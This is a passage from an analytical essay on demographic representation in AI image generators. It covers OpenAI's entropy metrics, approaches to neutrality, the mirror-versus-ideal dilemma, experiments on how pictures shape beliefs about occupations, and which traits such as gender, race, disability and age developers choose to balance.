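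| Characteristic | Largest group | Its share, DALL-E 3 | Its share, 4o | Entropy, DALL-E 3 | Entropy, 4o | Prompts with variety, DALL-E 3 | Prompts with variety, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men | 86% | 79% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Race | White | 90% | 67% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Skin tone | Light | 90% | 59% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |

The gender figures look inconsistent at first. If 79% of all the people are men and 21% are women, the formula gives

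−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

which is far above the reported 0.27. The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. Imagine ten prompts, eight of which always produce men while the other two always produce women. The pooled pictures are 80% male and have an entropy of 0.72, but each prompt scores zero, and so does their average.

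OpenAI's other measure supports this reading. Only 46% of the prompts for individuals produced more than one gender, so the other 54% gave the same gender all 20 times and had an entropy of zero. For the overall average to reach 0.27, the prompts with some variety must have averaged about 0.59, which is roughly the entropy of 17 people of one gender and three of the other. Most prompts therefore returned mainly one gender, which the pooled 79% doesn't show. The gaps are smaller for race and skin tone, with pooled entropies of about 0.53 and 0.67 against the reported 0.36 and 0.50.

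OpenAI said its future work on gender would focus on raising both measures, which it called key metrics for progress toward "a more representative model". Higher entropy means the shares are closer to equal. But the company added that it expected to reach neither end of the scale and used the number only to show a direction. With men at 79%, moving in that direction also brings the overall mix closer to any target with noticeably more women. People who disagree about the target could therefore agree on the next step.

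More varied output does not always match the workforce more closely. If 98% of workers in a job are men, a generator that matched the workforce exactly would have an entropy of only 0.14, and about two-thirds of its batches of 20 would contain no women. Its accuracy would lower its score on both of OpenAI's measures. Counting a higher score as progress here means valuing variety above a match with the workforce.

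Entropy also depends only on the sizes of the groups' shares, not on which group has which share, so it can rise even when a minority's share falls. As racial entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.36, Black people went from 0% to 19% of the individuals shown, while East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%.

OpenAI's other stated aims sometimes conflict with raising entropy. It eventually wants underspecified prompts to give results more localised to the user. In a country where nearly everyone belongs to the same one of OpenAI's seven racial categories, achieving this would lower the entropy score. For historical prompts about people whose identities are known, the company wants no variety at all. OpenAI weighed these aims against each other, perhaps sensibly, and its measures favour one of them.

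### Leaving the choice to the user

If the user states a gender, the system can simply follow the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which turned interviews with senior experts into rules for judging the neutrality of AI answers, counts faithfully carrying out a directed prompt as neutral. It counts refusing to engage with a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality. By analogy, a generator that draws a woman when the user asks for one is neutral.

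It is difficult to keep a correction neutral when a user types only "a doctor". The developer could have the system ask a question before every picture, but would still have to choose which traits to ask about, which answers to offer and what to do when the user skips the question. Adjustable settings don't avoid the problem either, because many people never open them and so get whatever the developer chose.

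Giving users control also rests on a moral judgment. Fisher and colleagues compare approaches to neutrality on user agency, usefulness, safety, clarity and fairness, and find that no approach achieves all five. A developer who lets a user generate a world with only white doctors puts that user's freedom ahead of the interests of the people left out.

### Declining to correct

A developer might accept all this and leave the default alone. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction in politics implicitly favours the stronger side. In image generation, inaction favours the groups the model already draws most often.

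The developer might reply that failing to fix a skew is not as bad as creating one. Many people draw that distinction between acts and omissions, and it may be right, but it is a moral view about responsibility, so the reply is not value-neutral. The uncorrected output is also partly the developer's work, since it depends on filtering and tuning as well as on what the web contained.

Still, declining to correct a skew does not always rest on a value judgement. A small company that has never counted the people in its outputs has made no such judgement. Sterkenburg uses a distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. His example, taken from earlier work by Ward, is a politician who owns a nursing home company and votes to expand health care benefits for the elderly. Money motivates him, but he can justify the vote by pointing to inequalities in health care. Similarly, a developer may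 leave a default in place because the team ran out of time, without considering who should appear. But once the developer knows about the skew and could change it, defending the decision requires a reason why something else mattered more. That reason may be cost, caution or accuracy, and each gives one good more weight than another.

The fourth step therefore holds for developers who know what their system produces and can change it. This doesn't imply that correcting is better than declining to correct, or that every correction is equally political.

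### Approximate neutrality

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal in machine learning "dead and buried" and asks how to separate legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones. Fisher and colleagues also reject complete neutrality but quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways for AI systems to approximate political neutrality. The table extends each to pictures of people.

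| Approximation | What it could mean for pictures of people | A drawback Fisher and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Draw no people | Users go without help |
| Avoidance | Draw something related, such as a stethoscope for "a doctor" | Users may be confused, and subtle bias can remain |
| Reasonable pluralism | Show several different people for each prompt | Someone must decide what counts as reasonable |
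| Output transparency | Label a picture as coming from a skewed default | A label does not remove the harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Use the same mix for every user | Users lose personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Fit the mix to each user's leanings | It may reinforce users' biases |
| System transparency | Publish the default distribution | Bias can influence people who know about it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer many generators with different defaults | Users may face contradictory results |

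These approaches can conflict, since a generator cannot both give everyone the same demographic mix and fit the mix to each user. Choosing among them requires a view of what neutrality should achieve.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the neutral answer to a contested question by how both sides rate it, with the aim that opposing sides can trust the same source. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. The method first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, it picks the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides detested equally would count as neutral.

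The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants, who rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The neutral choice was most often an answer that gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. Participants liked them nearly as much as answers written from their own side, with approval less than 10% lower.

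A similar survey could ask people who disagree about representation to rate sets of generated pictures. Satisfying both sides would be harder with a single picture than with text, which can give each view its own paragraph, although a set of four pictures might work. The organisers would also have to decide which groups count as sides and whether a small group's approval should weigh as much as a large one's. Stray and colleagues give the sides equal weight but allow for other choices. Their participants all lived in the United States, while an image generator may have users almost anywhere and depict people from almost anywhere.

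Neutrality does not need a neutral justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* notes that a principle of neutrality based on a value such as equality cannot be neutral about all values. Patten accepts this and treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. A country that stays out of a quarrel between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third is still neutral in that quarrel, even though its reason is partisan. For Patten, a state should be neutral because its citizens deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, though a weightier reason can override this one. He judges neutrality by whether the policy itself gives rival ways of life equal help or hindrance, rather than by its intentions or effects.

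A developer can aim for this limited kind of neutrality by publishing one rule, applying it to nurses as well as engineers, and giving reasons that people with different politics could accept. Adobe's rule for Firefly in 2023 met part of that standard, since it used the population of the user's country for every job, whichever group gained or lost. The reason for the rule, to represent the population fairly, was more open to dispute. Someone who thinks pictures of doctors should resemble the country's actual doctors would reject that reason, however evenly the rule was applied.

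## Should outputs mirror the world or an ideal?

Some people want AI-generated pictures of doctors to match the demographics of real doctors, and others want them to show a fairer profession than the one that exists. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, argue that both wishes have some merit and that a developer often can't satisfy both. They wrote about language models, but most of their argument also applies to pictures.

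### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

Deery and Bailey call an output descriptively accurate if it matches the facts in the respect that matters for the task, and normatively correct if it reflects the world as it ought to be, on some view. We expect only descriptive accuracy from a camera. To show why, they imagine one called the iBlur, which blurs out anything morally objectionable. If someone robs a shop, the iBlur blurs the robbery, and the police have no picture of the robber's face. The device fails as a camera, and it also destroys information that people need for the moral purpose of holding the robber to account.

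Language models raise the same conflict. One well-known model completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which accurately reflected a sexist pattern in how people write. Correcting the model removes evidence that researchers could use to study and reduce that sexism. But if developers leave the association in place, they pass it on to everyone who uses products built on the model, and some of those users may repeat it in text that later models learn from.

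Deery and Bailey think developers have to weigh these drawbacks case by case, and that the right choice depends heavily on the task. If a politician makes a sexist remark, live captions should reproduce it exactly. But if someone asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, the chatbot should never give the sexist answer, however often that answer appeared in its training text. An image generator asked for "a doctor" seems closer to the chatbot, since the user hasn't given it a particular doctor to reproduce.

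One example is a Google image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Google had changed its results to show a higher share. The change might hide a real disparity from people who could have used the pictures as evidence of it. However, Deery and Bailey doubt that the original results were accurate. The dilemma arises only when an output is biased because it is accurate, since correcting a biased and inaccurate output doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

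This condition matters for image generators because many of their defaults are further from equality than the real world is. Stable Diffusion drew women as about 10% of engineers, while the American figure is 16%. Raising the share to 16% would make the pictures both more accurate and more equal, and raising it further would trade accuracy for equality. Women are 82% of American social workers but were 22% of those that one version drew, so a developer could raise the share to 50% before the two aims conflicted. People who disagree about whether outputs should mirror the world or an ideal could therefore agree on a good deal of correction, at least if they accept the American workforce as the comparison.

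### Can a picture of an invented doctor be inaccurate?

A photorealistic generator produces images that look like photographs but don't record a real scene. A picture of an invented doctor can't misrepresent the doctor's gender the way a photograph of a real person can, because there is no fact to get wrong. If this were the only consideration, a developer could decide who the doctor is as freely as a novelist could, without sacrificing descriptive accuracy.

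A set of pictures can mislead even when no single picture does. If a brochure for a rainy city shows ten genuine photographs, all taken on sunny days, a reader who takes them as typical will pack the wrong clothes. Pictures of doctors can mislead in the same way if people treat them as evidence of who works in the profession.

The picture's purpose also matters. Deery and Bailey give the example of a family photograph that accurately shows both the family's smiles and a hole in the gutter behind them. Friends who receive it as a holiday card care about the smiles, while a builder pricing the repair cares about the hole. Similarly, the gender of a doctor pictured on a get-well card is unlikely to mislead anyone, but readers of a magazine feature on who practises medicine in Britain could reasonably take its illustrations as a guide to the facts.

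The case for accuracy depends partly on whether people draw conclusions from pictures of strangers. Several experiments have tested this.

### Do pictures change what people believe?

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans sets of image search results for four jobs that most people know nothing about: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. For each job, each participant saw, at random, either a set with 90% men or one with equal numbers of men and women. These proportions came from Google searches for "person" in different countries. Results in Hungary and Turkey were about 90% men, and those in Iceland and Finland were close to even.

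Before seeing any pictures, most participants thought a man was more likely than a woman to do each job. After they saw a set with equal numbers of men and women, 58% of answers named a woman, a rise of about 19 percentage points. After a set with 90% men, 31% did, which was not significantly different from before. The participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. The paper's test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 64% of the time after an equal set and 39% of the time after a mostly male one. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, some sets contained 70% women. Seeing these sets moved people's expectations firmly towards women, and in the last experiment participants hired women about 33 percentage points more often than after seeing mostly male sets.

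These are large effects for a single viewing, but Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure jobs because participants had no existing idea of who does them. Familiar jobs probably leave less room for change. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. Vlasceanu and Amodio also measured opinions right after participants saw the pictures, and the hiring decisions were hypothetical.

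In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues used more familiar occupations. They recruited 423 Americans and split them into three groups. People in the first group each searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture for every one. Those in the second did the same with Google News and written descriptions, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women, from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

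The uploaded pictures were much more gendered than the written descriptions, by an average of 0.42 regardless of which gender was favoured. People who had searched for pictures reported gender associations that were stronger by 0.06, about a seventh of the difference in what people had seen. A test of unconscious associations gave weaker results, which the researchers call suggestive, but the image group still scored higher than the control group three days later.

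The experiment compared pictures with text, so it doesn't directly show what a more balanced set of pictures would do. But the group that read descriptions ended up with almost the same associations as the control group. The less gendered material neither added to people's existing associations nor reduced them. A developer who wants to weaken a stereotype may need to depict people who don't fit it, which goes further than avoiding harm.

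In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that pictures of one characteristic can affect beliefs about another. In American census data, working women are not systematically younger than working men, but they look younger across well over a million online images. In an experiment with 459 people, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job estimated the average age in that job to be 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man did. The differences were smaller when compared with a control group that saw no pictures of workers, with estimates 1.75 years lower after uploading a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a man. Participants picked their own pictures, so some of the difference may reflect what they already believed. Still, a developer who doubles the number of female executives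 and makes nearly all of them look thirty could correct a false impression about gender but create one about age.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on generated images. In a preregistered experiment, people who saw a racially and gender-inclusive set of generated faces showed less racial and gender bias afterwards, and people who saw a non-inclusive set showed more. The researchers found no evidence that labelling the faces as AI-generated made a significant difference. This weakens the comparison with novels, because people can apparently know that the doctors they see are invented and still draw conclusions about real ones.

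Results from older media are similar. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues describe three experiments, each with 600 Americans, using fashion magazine covers and film posters. They report that inclusive images can reduce bias against minorities, while images of only white people or mostly men may reinforce it.

However, favorable pictures can also lower opinions of real people. In the hiring experiment described earlier, Alvero and colleagues found that seeing attractive generated faces made participants harsher on real applicants. Participants don't seem to have simply disliked the generated applicants, whom they rated slightly more trustworthy. Real applicants may have looked worse by comparison. If so, a correction that fills images of a profession with flawless women could raise expectations that real women in it fail to meet.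 The experiment did not test this, but the risk is realistic because human raters in that study found faces from all 23 generators more attractive than photographs of real people, even though the prompts never mentioned looks.

These studies make it likely that corrected pictures can change beliefs, at least briefly. They provide much less evidence about lasting effects, since the follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues ended after three days and ordinary users see generated people among thousands of other images. Not all such experiments test a correction, either. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used 100 Stable Diffusion portraits of financial managers, 85% of them white men, but its control group saw fractal patterns. This comparison can measure the influence of the skewed default, but a developer choosing between targets needs a comparison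 between pictures of two different sets of people.

### The case for copying reality

If people learn from pictures, a developer has a reason to avoid teaching them falsehoods. Silk (2024) makes this argument about CEOs in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*. Women run only about a tenth of the largest American companies. If generated pictures made the share look far higher, people might not notice the inequality and would be less prepared to deal with it. This is a concern about justice as well as accuracy, so someone who wants more women in senior jobs could share it.

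One practical weakness of a proportional target is that hardly anyone sees enough pictures to notice the proportion. Suppose 10% of a generator's CEOs are women, and the system chooses each person independently. A user who asks for four pictures then has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of getting only men. With equal shares, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

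| Share of women in the target | Users who see only men | Users who see only women | Users who see both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | 0.01% | 34.4% |
| 33% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 75.2% |

A mix that is faithful overall can therefore look uniform to most users. Coordinating the images within each batch hardly helps. If women make up 10% of the images, a batch of four contains 0.4 women on average, so at least 60% of batches must show only men. A user would need 29 independently generated pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman. With equal shares, the developer could put two women and two men in every batch.

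The user who sees four men can't tell whether the job is 90% male or entirely male, and that difference matters to a girl wondering whether she could do it. A defender of the proportional target can reply that the user has still learned something true, since most of these CEOs are men. But if the aim is to inform people about inequality, one sentence giving the actual figure would inform them better than four pictures.

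An accurate average can also hide inequality. Gupta and Brown note that the official American category closest to "scientist" is 48% women, but women are about 20% of physicists and about 75% of psychologists. A generator that used the 48% figure for every scientist would match the official statistic but hide the shortage of women in physics. Silk's worry about idealised pictures therefore also applies to pictures based on accurate averages.

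The other objection is that faithful pictures can help to preserve the inequality they depict. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments, people who saw mostly male sets of images still expected a man, and then hired fewer women. If something similar happens outside the laboratory, pictures that match today's workforce slightly affect tomorrow's. Nobody has measured how large that effect is for real jobs, and it could well be tiny compared with the effects of childcare, schooling or employers' habits. But defenders of copying reality can't easily dismiss it, because they also assume that pictures influence people when they warn that idealised ones mislead.

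### The case for equal shares

The calculation above is probably the best argument for a uniform target. Such a target lets nearly every user see both women and men, including those who ask for only a few pictures. It also covers prompts such as "a happy person", for which no one has reliable statistics. A developer can defend it without claiming that half of all CEOs are women, because the pictures would show that women can do the job, which is true whatever their current share of CEOs.

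Silk objects that some viewers will take the pictures as a claim about current figures anyway. How much this matters depends on what else they know. An adult who follows the news is unlikely to conclude from a few illustrations that women run half of the Fortune 500, but a child or someone looking at an occupation for the first time might. The participants who had never heard of perukers were in that position, and they responded strongly. The developer could publish the real figures alongside the pictures, but users will paste the pictures into slides and websites without the figures.

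Pictures showing equal numbers of men and women also don't guarantee that viewers will judge the two equally. After seeing such pictures, Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants chose the female applicant about 64% of the time. They may have leaned towards women for other reasons, since the researchers didn't ask anyone to choose an applicant before seeing the pictures. But a developer who wants equal treatment can't assume that a 50% target will produce it.

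A more basic objection is that the rule also applies to undesirable roles. Most thieves are men, and few people would feel that women deserve half of the pictures of thieves. If equality between groups were valuable in itself, it would be valuable there too. People who defend equal shares for CEOs seem to care mainly about access to roles that others respect. They could answer that a simple rule is easier to check and harder to manipulate than one that requires a developer to decide which roles are desirable. That is a good administrative reason, but in giving it they concede that the rule sometimes gives women and men equal shares where nobody has a reason to want them.

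### The case for over-representation

If the concern is exclusion from respected roles, a developer might target it directly. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) trace this idea to defences of affirmative action by the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Nagel. Thomson defended it as compensation for past and present exclusion from jobs, while Nagel argued that it contributes to the common good and need not be unjust. Some computer scientists have suggested temporarily over-representing a group in images, for instance in advertising, to draw attention to bias against it.

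A compensatory target could even make people's overall impressions more accurate, because they see pictures from many sources. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found that men made up about 57% of the people in Google Images on average, against 54% of the American workforce. Fashion magazines are further from the populations they serve. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found white models on 86% of the *Vogue Japan* covers they analysed. If 10% of CEOs are women and someone gets half of their pictures of CEOs from media that show 5% women, an image generator that supplies the other half has to show 15% for the total to match reality.

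No developer knows what else each user sees, so none can say whether 15% is enough, whether 30% is too much, or when a temporary measure should end. Proportional and uniform targets at least provide a number. A developer could survey what people believe about each job and end the measure when the average belief is accurate, but this would require repeated surveys for thousands of jobs.

Over-representing a group in pictures also doesn't directly compensate anyone, whereas affirmative action in hiring gives someone a job. A company whose managers are all men could fill its brochure with generated female executives and look more equal than it is. The invented women would then help hide the exclusion that the target was meant to compensate for. The best reply is that pictures can influence decisions about real people, as they did in the hiring experiments with perukers and lapidaries. If that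 influence is weak for familiar jobs, the argument from compensation would be much weaker, though the argument about correcting other media would still hold.

### What users say they want

A developer who finds none of these arguments decisive might let users set the demographic mix, since users know what their pictures are for. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki built a version of Stable Diffusion that allows this, partly because users may object when groups appear less often than they do in the users' own societies. But the developer still needs some idea of what users who never set a mix would have wanted.

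Richter, Krügel and Uhl surveyed 719 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants answered 15 questions of the form "how many out of 10 firefighters are men?". Six concerned CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers (the paper calls them "kindergartners"), thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on subjects such as depression, were meant to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then viewed 11 AI-generated images of one of the six categories, assigned at random. Each image showed ten people, and the number of women or men rose from none to ten across the images, or fell from ten to none. Participants said which mix they considered appropriate.

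In all six categories, the mix participants wanted was, on average, on the same side of 50% as the mix they believed to be real. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, the two averages did not differ significantly. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. The table shows how individuals' answers compared with their own beliefs about reality.

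| Category | Men, as participants estimated | Wanted the believed share | Wanted an even split | Wanted the minority to outnumber the majority | Wanted a smaller majority | Wanted a larger majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
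| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% |

The remaining participants in each row had believed the group to be balanced, or were wrong about which gender was the majority.

Overall, 26% of answers matched the believed share exactly, 5% chose an even split and 12% reversed the majority. The paper treats these as support for proportional, uniform and compensatory targets respectively, and concludes that people prefer statistical alignment. The 26% probably underestimates how many answers were meant to match the believed share. Two-thirds of the answers in the last two columns were only one person in ten away from it, and some participants may have forgotten which of their 15 estimates they were trying to match.

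In another 14% of answers, participants chose a picture with only the majority gender, such as ten male firefighters, even though they knew the real group was mixed. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted typical examples. Wanting typical examples is different from wanting accuracy, and a generator that followed this preference would exaggerate real-world gender imbalances, as many already do.

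The finding is also weaker for CEOs than the paper's title suggests. An answer counts as compensatory only if women outnumber men, but someone who believes that 20% of CEOs are women and wants 30% in the picture is also asking for over-representation. Adding up the relevant columns shows that 64% of participants wanted more women among the CEOs than they believed there were, and 12% wanted fewer. Half wanted more men among the nurses. On average, participants thought that men were 80% of CEOs and that about 66% would be appropriate, a gap too large for forgetfulness alone to explain. Participants do seem to prefer pictures that reflect reality, but only partly. In the analysis that allowed for the type of category, when participants' estimate of the share of men was ten percentage points higher, the share they wanted was only four or five points higher.

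The test also used group pictures, in which a viewer can count the women, but most prompts for "a CEO" produce a picture of one person. Someone who finds three women in a group of ten appropriate has not said how often a picture of a single CEO should show a woman. All the participants were American, and the study covered only gender.

Even if people clearly preferred outputs that match reality, a developer would not have a number to use, because people prefer the reality they perceive. Participants estimated that 20% of CEOs are women, which is higher than the 11% for the Fortune 500 but lower than the 33.0% for all American chief executives. The mix they considered appropriate, about 34% women, almost exactly matches the figure for all chief executives. A developer who wants to respect these answers could copy people's estimates, errors included, or copy official statistics and give people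 something other than what they chose. If participants had seen the true figures first, they might have picked a different image.

People's perceptions also depend partly on the pictures they see. If a generator shows mostly male engineers and its users come to expect them, a later survey will find that users want mostly male engineers. Richter and colleagues recommend research into this kind of feedback loop. Until someone measures it, a developer can't be sure how much a preference survey reflects independent judgement and how much it reflects the defaults people have already seen.

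The paper acknowledges that preferences alone don't determine what is ethically appropriate, and asks designers who depart from them to state their reasons openly. Gender is a fairly easy test of that principle, because most people at least know whether most nurses or firefighters are men or women. Beliefs about the ethnicity of thieves are more likely to contain prejudice. If most users preferred pictures that matched those beliefs, a developer who provided them would spread the prejudice to people who don't share it and harm a group that had no say.

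## Which characteristics should be corrected

A developer who balances only gender and skin tone in pictures of doctors has in effect decided not to balance age, disability, body shape, religion, caste, class, sexual orientation or nationality. Many of these characteristics are still visible in the pictures. If a generator used to draw slim white men of about thirty-five, the corrected version may draw slim men and women of about thirty-five with a range of skin tones.

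OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in images from an early trial mostly looked white, young and female, and that the model tended towards a Western point of view. The people also tended to match conventional ideals of beauty, which OpenAI warned could leave viewers dissatisfied with their own bodies. The company responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' prompts, but the demographic tests it described covered only race and gender, not whether the people became older or more ordinary-looking.

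The female majority seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2025 figures, in which most of the people DALL-E 3 drew were men. The 2023 finding came from early users' requests, some of which may have specified women, while the 2025 figures came from OpenAI's underspecified test prompts.

### Five criteria and five hard cases

People have too many characteristics for a developer to balance them all, so the developer needs a way to choose. It could correct the characteristics that discrimination law protects, those that people have been treated unjustly for, or those where research shows that skewed pictures do harm. It could also correct any characteristic visible in the output, or any that is irrelevant to the user's request. The table applies these criteria to five changes a developer might consider.

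| Criterion | More wheelchair users among office workers | More same-sex couples for "a couple" | More older programmers | More ordinary-looking people in portraits | Fewer men among "thieves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect the characteristic? | In many countries | Depends on the country | Often, in employment | Rarely | Yes, if it protects both sexes |
| Is there a history of unjust treatment? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
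| Is there evidence that skewed pictures do harm? | Little research | Little research | Some, indirect | Some | Little research |
| Is it visible in the output? | Yes | Yes, if both partners appear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it irrelevant to the request? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Discrimination law gives a developer a list of protected characteristics that legislators have debated, which is easier to defend than a list its own staff wrote. But the lists differ between countries, and some countries punish same-sex relationships. A company that followed local law everywhere would leave out same-sex couples where people already see them least. Discrimination law also mostly concerns decisions such as hiring, and it usually protects men and women alike, so it gives no reason to correct a gender imbalance in pictures of CEOs but not in pictures of thieves.

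A history of unjust treatment is a reason to correct the underrepresentation of women among programmers but not among thieves, since women have not been unjustly excluded from theft. It is harder to say whether age should be corrected. Older programmers meet prejudice from some employers, but most people grow old, so the old are not a separate group whose disadvantage passes from parents to children. The relevant history also depends on the country. A developer who thinks only of American history will include race and probably overlook caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia.

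Evidence of harm is a less objective criterion than it sounds, because it depends on what researchers have chosen to study. Most of the papers that Wan and colleagues surveyed dealt with gender. In the experiment on looks, attractive generated faces lowered people's ratings of real job applicants. None of the experiments on beliefs described earlier tested disability or sexual orientation. A developer who waits for evidence will therefore keep correcting the characteristics that already get the most attention.

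All five cases pass the visibility test, so the test can't rank them. It is more useful for ruling characteristics out, but it can also rule out people who have a good claim to appear. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) collected 119,680 images from 17 image generators, using prompts such as "photo of a disabled person". All 17 models drew mostly wheelchair users for "disabled". The study left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see, which is reasonable for a test of pictures. But the American figures it cites show that cognitive impairments are slightly more common than mobility impairments, affecting 13.8% of adults compared with 12.2%.

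Targets based on population figures are hard to apply to disability, because many disabilities don't show in an image. About 16% of people worldwide have a disability. If a developer raised the share of disabled people in images of office workers to 16%, and the generator put nearly all of them in wheelchairs, wheelchair users would appear far too often and people with other disabilities would still be mostly missing. Text can include disabilities that images can't easily show, because a story can mention that its hero has epilepsy.

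Relevance to the request also helps more with ruling out characteristics than with choosing among the rest. Using a wheelchair has no bearing on whether someone is an office worker, but it matters if the user asks for a firefighter climbing a ladder. Looks can be relevant too, since someone who asks for a portrait may want a flattering one. But almost everything else about a person is irrelevant to most jobs, and few people would ask a developer to balance traits like baldness and left-handedness.

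No single criterion handles all five cases well. A developer could use visibility and relevance to choose candidate characteristics, then rank them by injustice and harm. Wheelchair users and same-sex couples would then come first because of past injustice. Older programmers and ordinary-looking people would have a weaker claim, and there would be little reason to include more women among the thieves. Another developer might reasonably put looks first, because the evidence of harm is stronger and the skew affects nearly every picture of a person.

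### Different characteristics need different targets

Once a characteristic is chosen, there is still the question of what share each group should get. Men and women are each about half of the population. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, accepts this as a reason to represent them equally, particularly in well-paid jobs and leadership. But Peinl rejects the same target for same-sex couples and transgender people, who can have equal rights without appearing in half of all pictures.

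When nobody specifies which characteristics to correct, language models can choose different ones. Peinl had several models reword prompts for image generators. For "a happy couple", ChatGPT made half of the couples same-sex, while Claude mainly varied ethnicity and age. A proportional target would have the opposite drawback of showing same-sex couples too rarely, as it does with female CEOs. If 2% of a country's couples are same-sex, a user who asks for four pictures has only about an 8% chance of seeing a same-sex couple.

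Rewording also changed characteristics that developers seldom measure. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people at work, the share of disabled people rose from zero to between 3.5% and 10.3%, depending on which language model did the rewording. The share of old people rose from 6.8% to between 9.8% and 19.3%. Each set showed only about sixty people, so the number of disabled people after rewording ranged from two to seven.

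Developers have no census of people's looks to match, and even the words for describing bodies are unreliable. Given the language models' prompts for a "curvy" fashion model, the image generator Flux produced someone who still looked athletic, only less thin than the others, while another generator, SDXL, produced a much larger person. A developer who set a target share of "curvy" people would therefore get different bodies from different generators.

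### Should unflattering roles be balanced too?

Peinl argues that a correction should not raise women's share of generated criminals above their share in crime statistics. In Germany, women are 18% of people sentenced by courts but 5.6% of prisoners, so a developer who accepts this argument must still choose between the two figures. On average, participants in Richter and colleagues' study also wanted a male majority among generated thieves.

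A man might object that it is one-sided to raise women to half of the CEOs while leaving the thieves mostly male, because men lose share in the admired role and keep it in the despised one. The reply depends on the aim of the correction. If the aim is to show that women can reach respected jobs, thieves are outside its scope. If it is to stop a generator from exaggerating stereotypes, a generator that draws only male thieves should include some women, but it need not go beyond women's measured share of thieves.

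Race is different because unflattering roles harm the group that appears in them too often. In Peinl's test, SDXL drew four Black faces for "a thug". After the language model Mistral reworded the prompt, SDXL drew four white men, which only moved the stereotype to another group. ChatGPT's rewording asked for a woman in gang-style clothes, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a man in a hood. For "terrorist", Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 covered the person's face without any rewording, so the picture showed no ethnicity. This is a good way to leave a characteristic out, but it would not work for most roles.

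### How the categories are drawn

Balancing race requires sorting the generated people by race. They can't report their own, so software or a human rater has to guess it from the face. Peinl notes, citing earlier research, that such labels often don't match how people see themselves, because race is partly a social and political category. Skin tone is easier to assess from an image, but balancing it doesn't balance race. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, skin tones became more varied while the share of East Asian people fell.

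The choice of scale also matters, because "equal shares of every skin tone" is an incomplete instruction without one. The Fitzpatrick scale at first covered only white skin, and types for brown and black skin were added later. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his scale to cover darker skin in more detail. If each category got an equal share of the pictures, the two lightest Fitzpatrick types would get a third of them, whereas the two lightest Monk shades would get a fifth.

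Smith and colleagues found that automated audits typically sort people into two genders and six skin tones. Adding a non-binary category would make the count more complete, but non-binary people have no agreed look, so an image generator could only show that someone is non-binary through stereotyped hair, clothes or make-up. In text, a writer can use the pronoun "they" instead.

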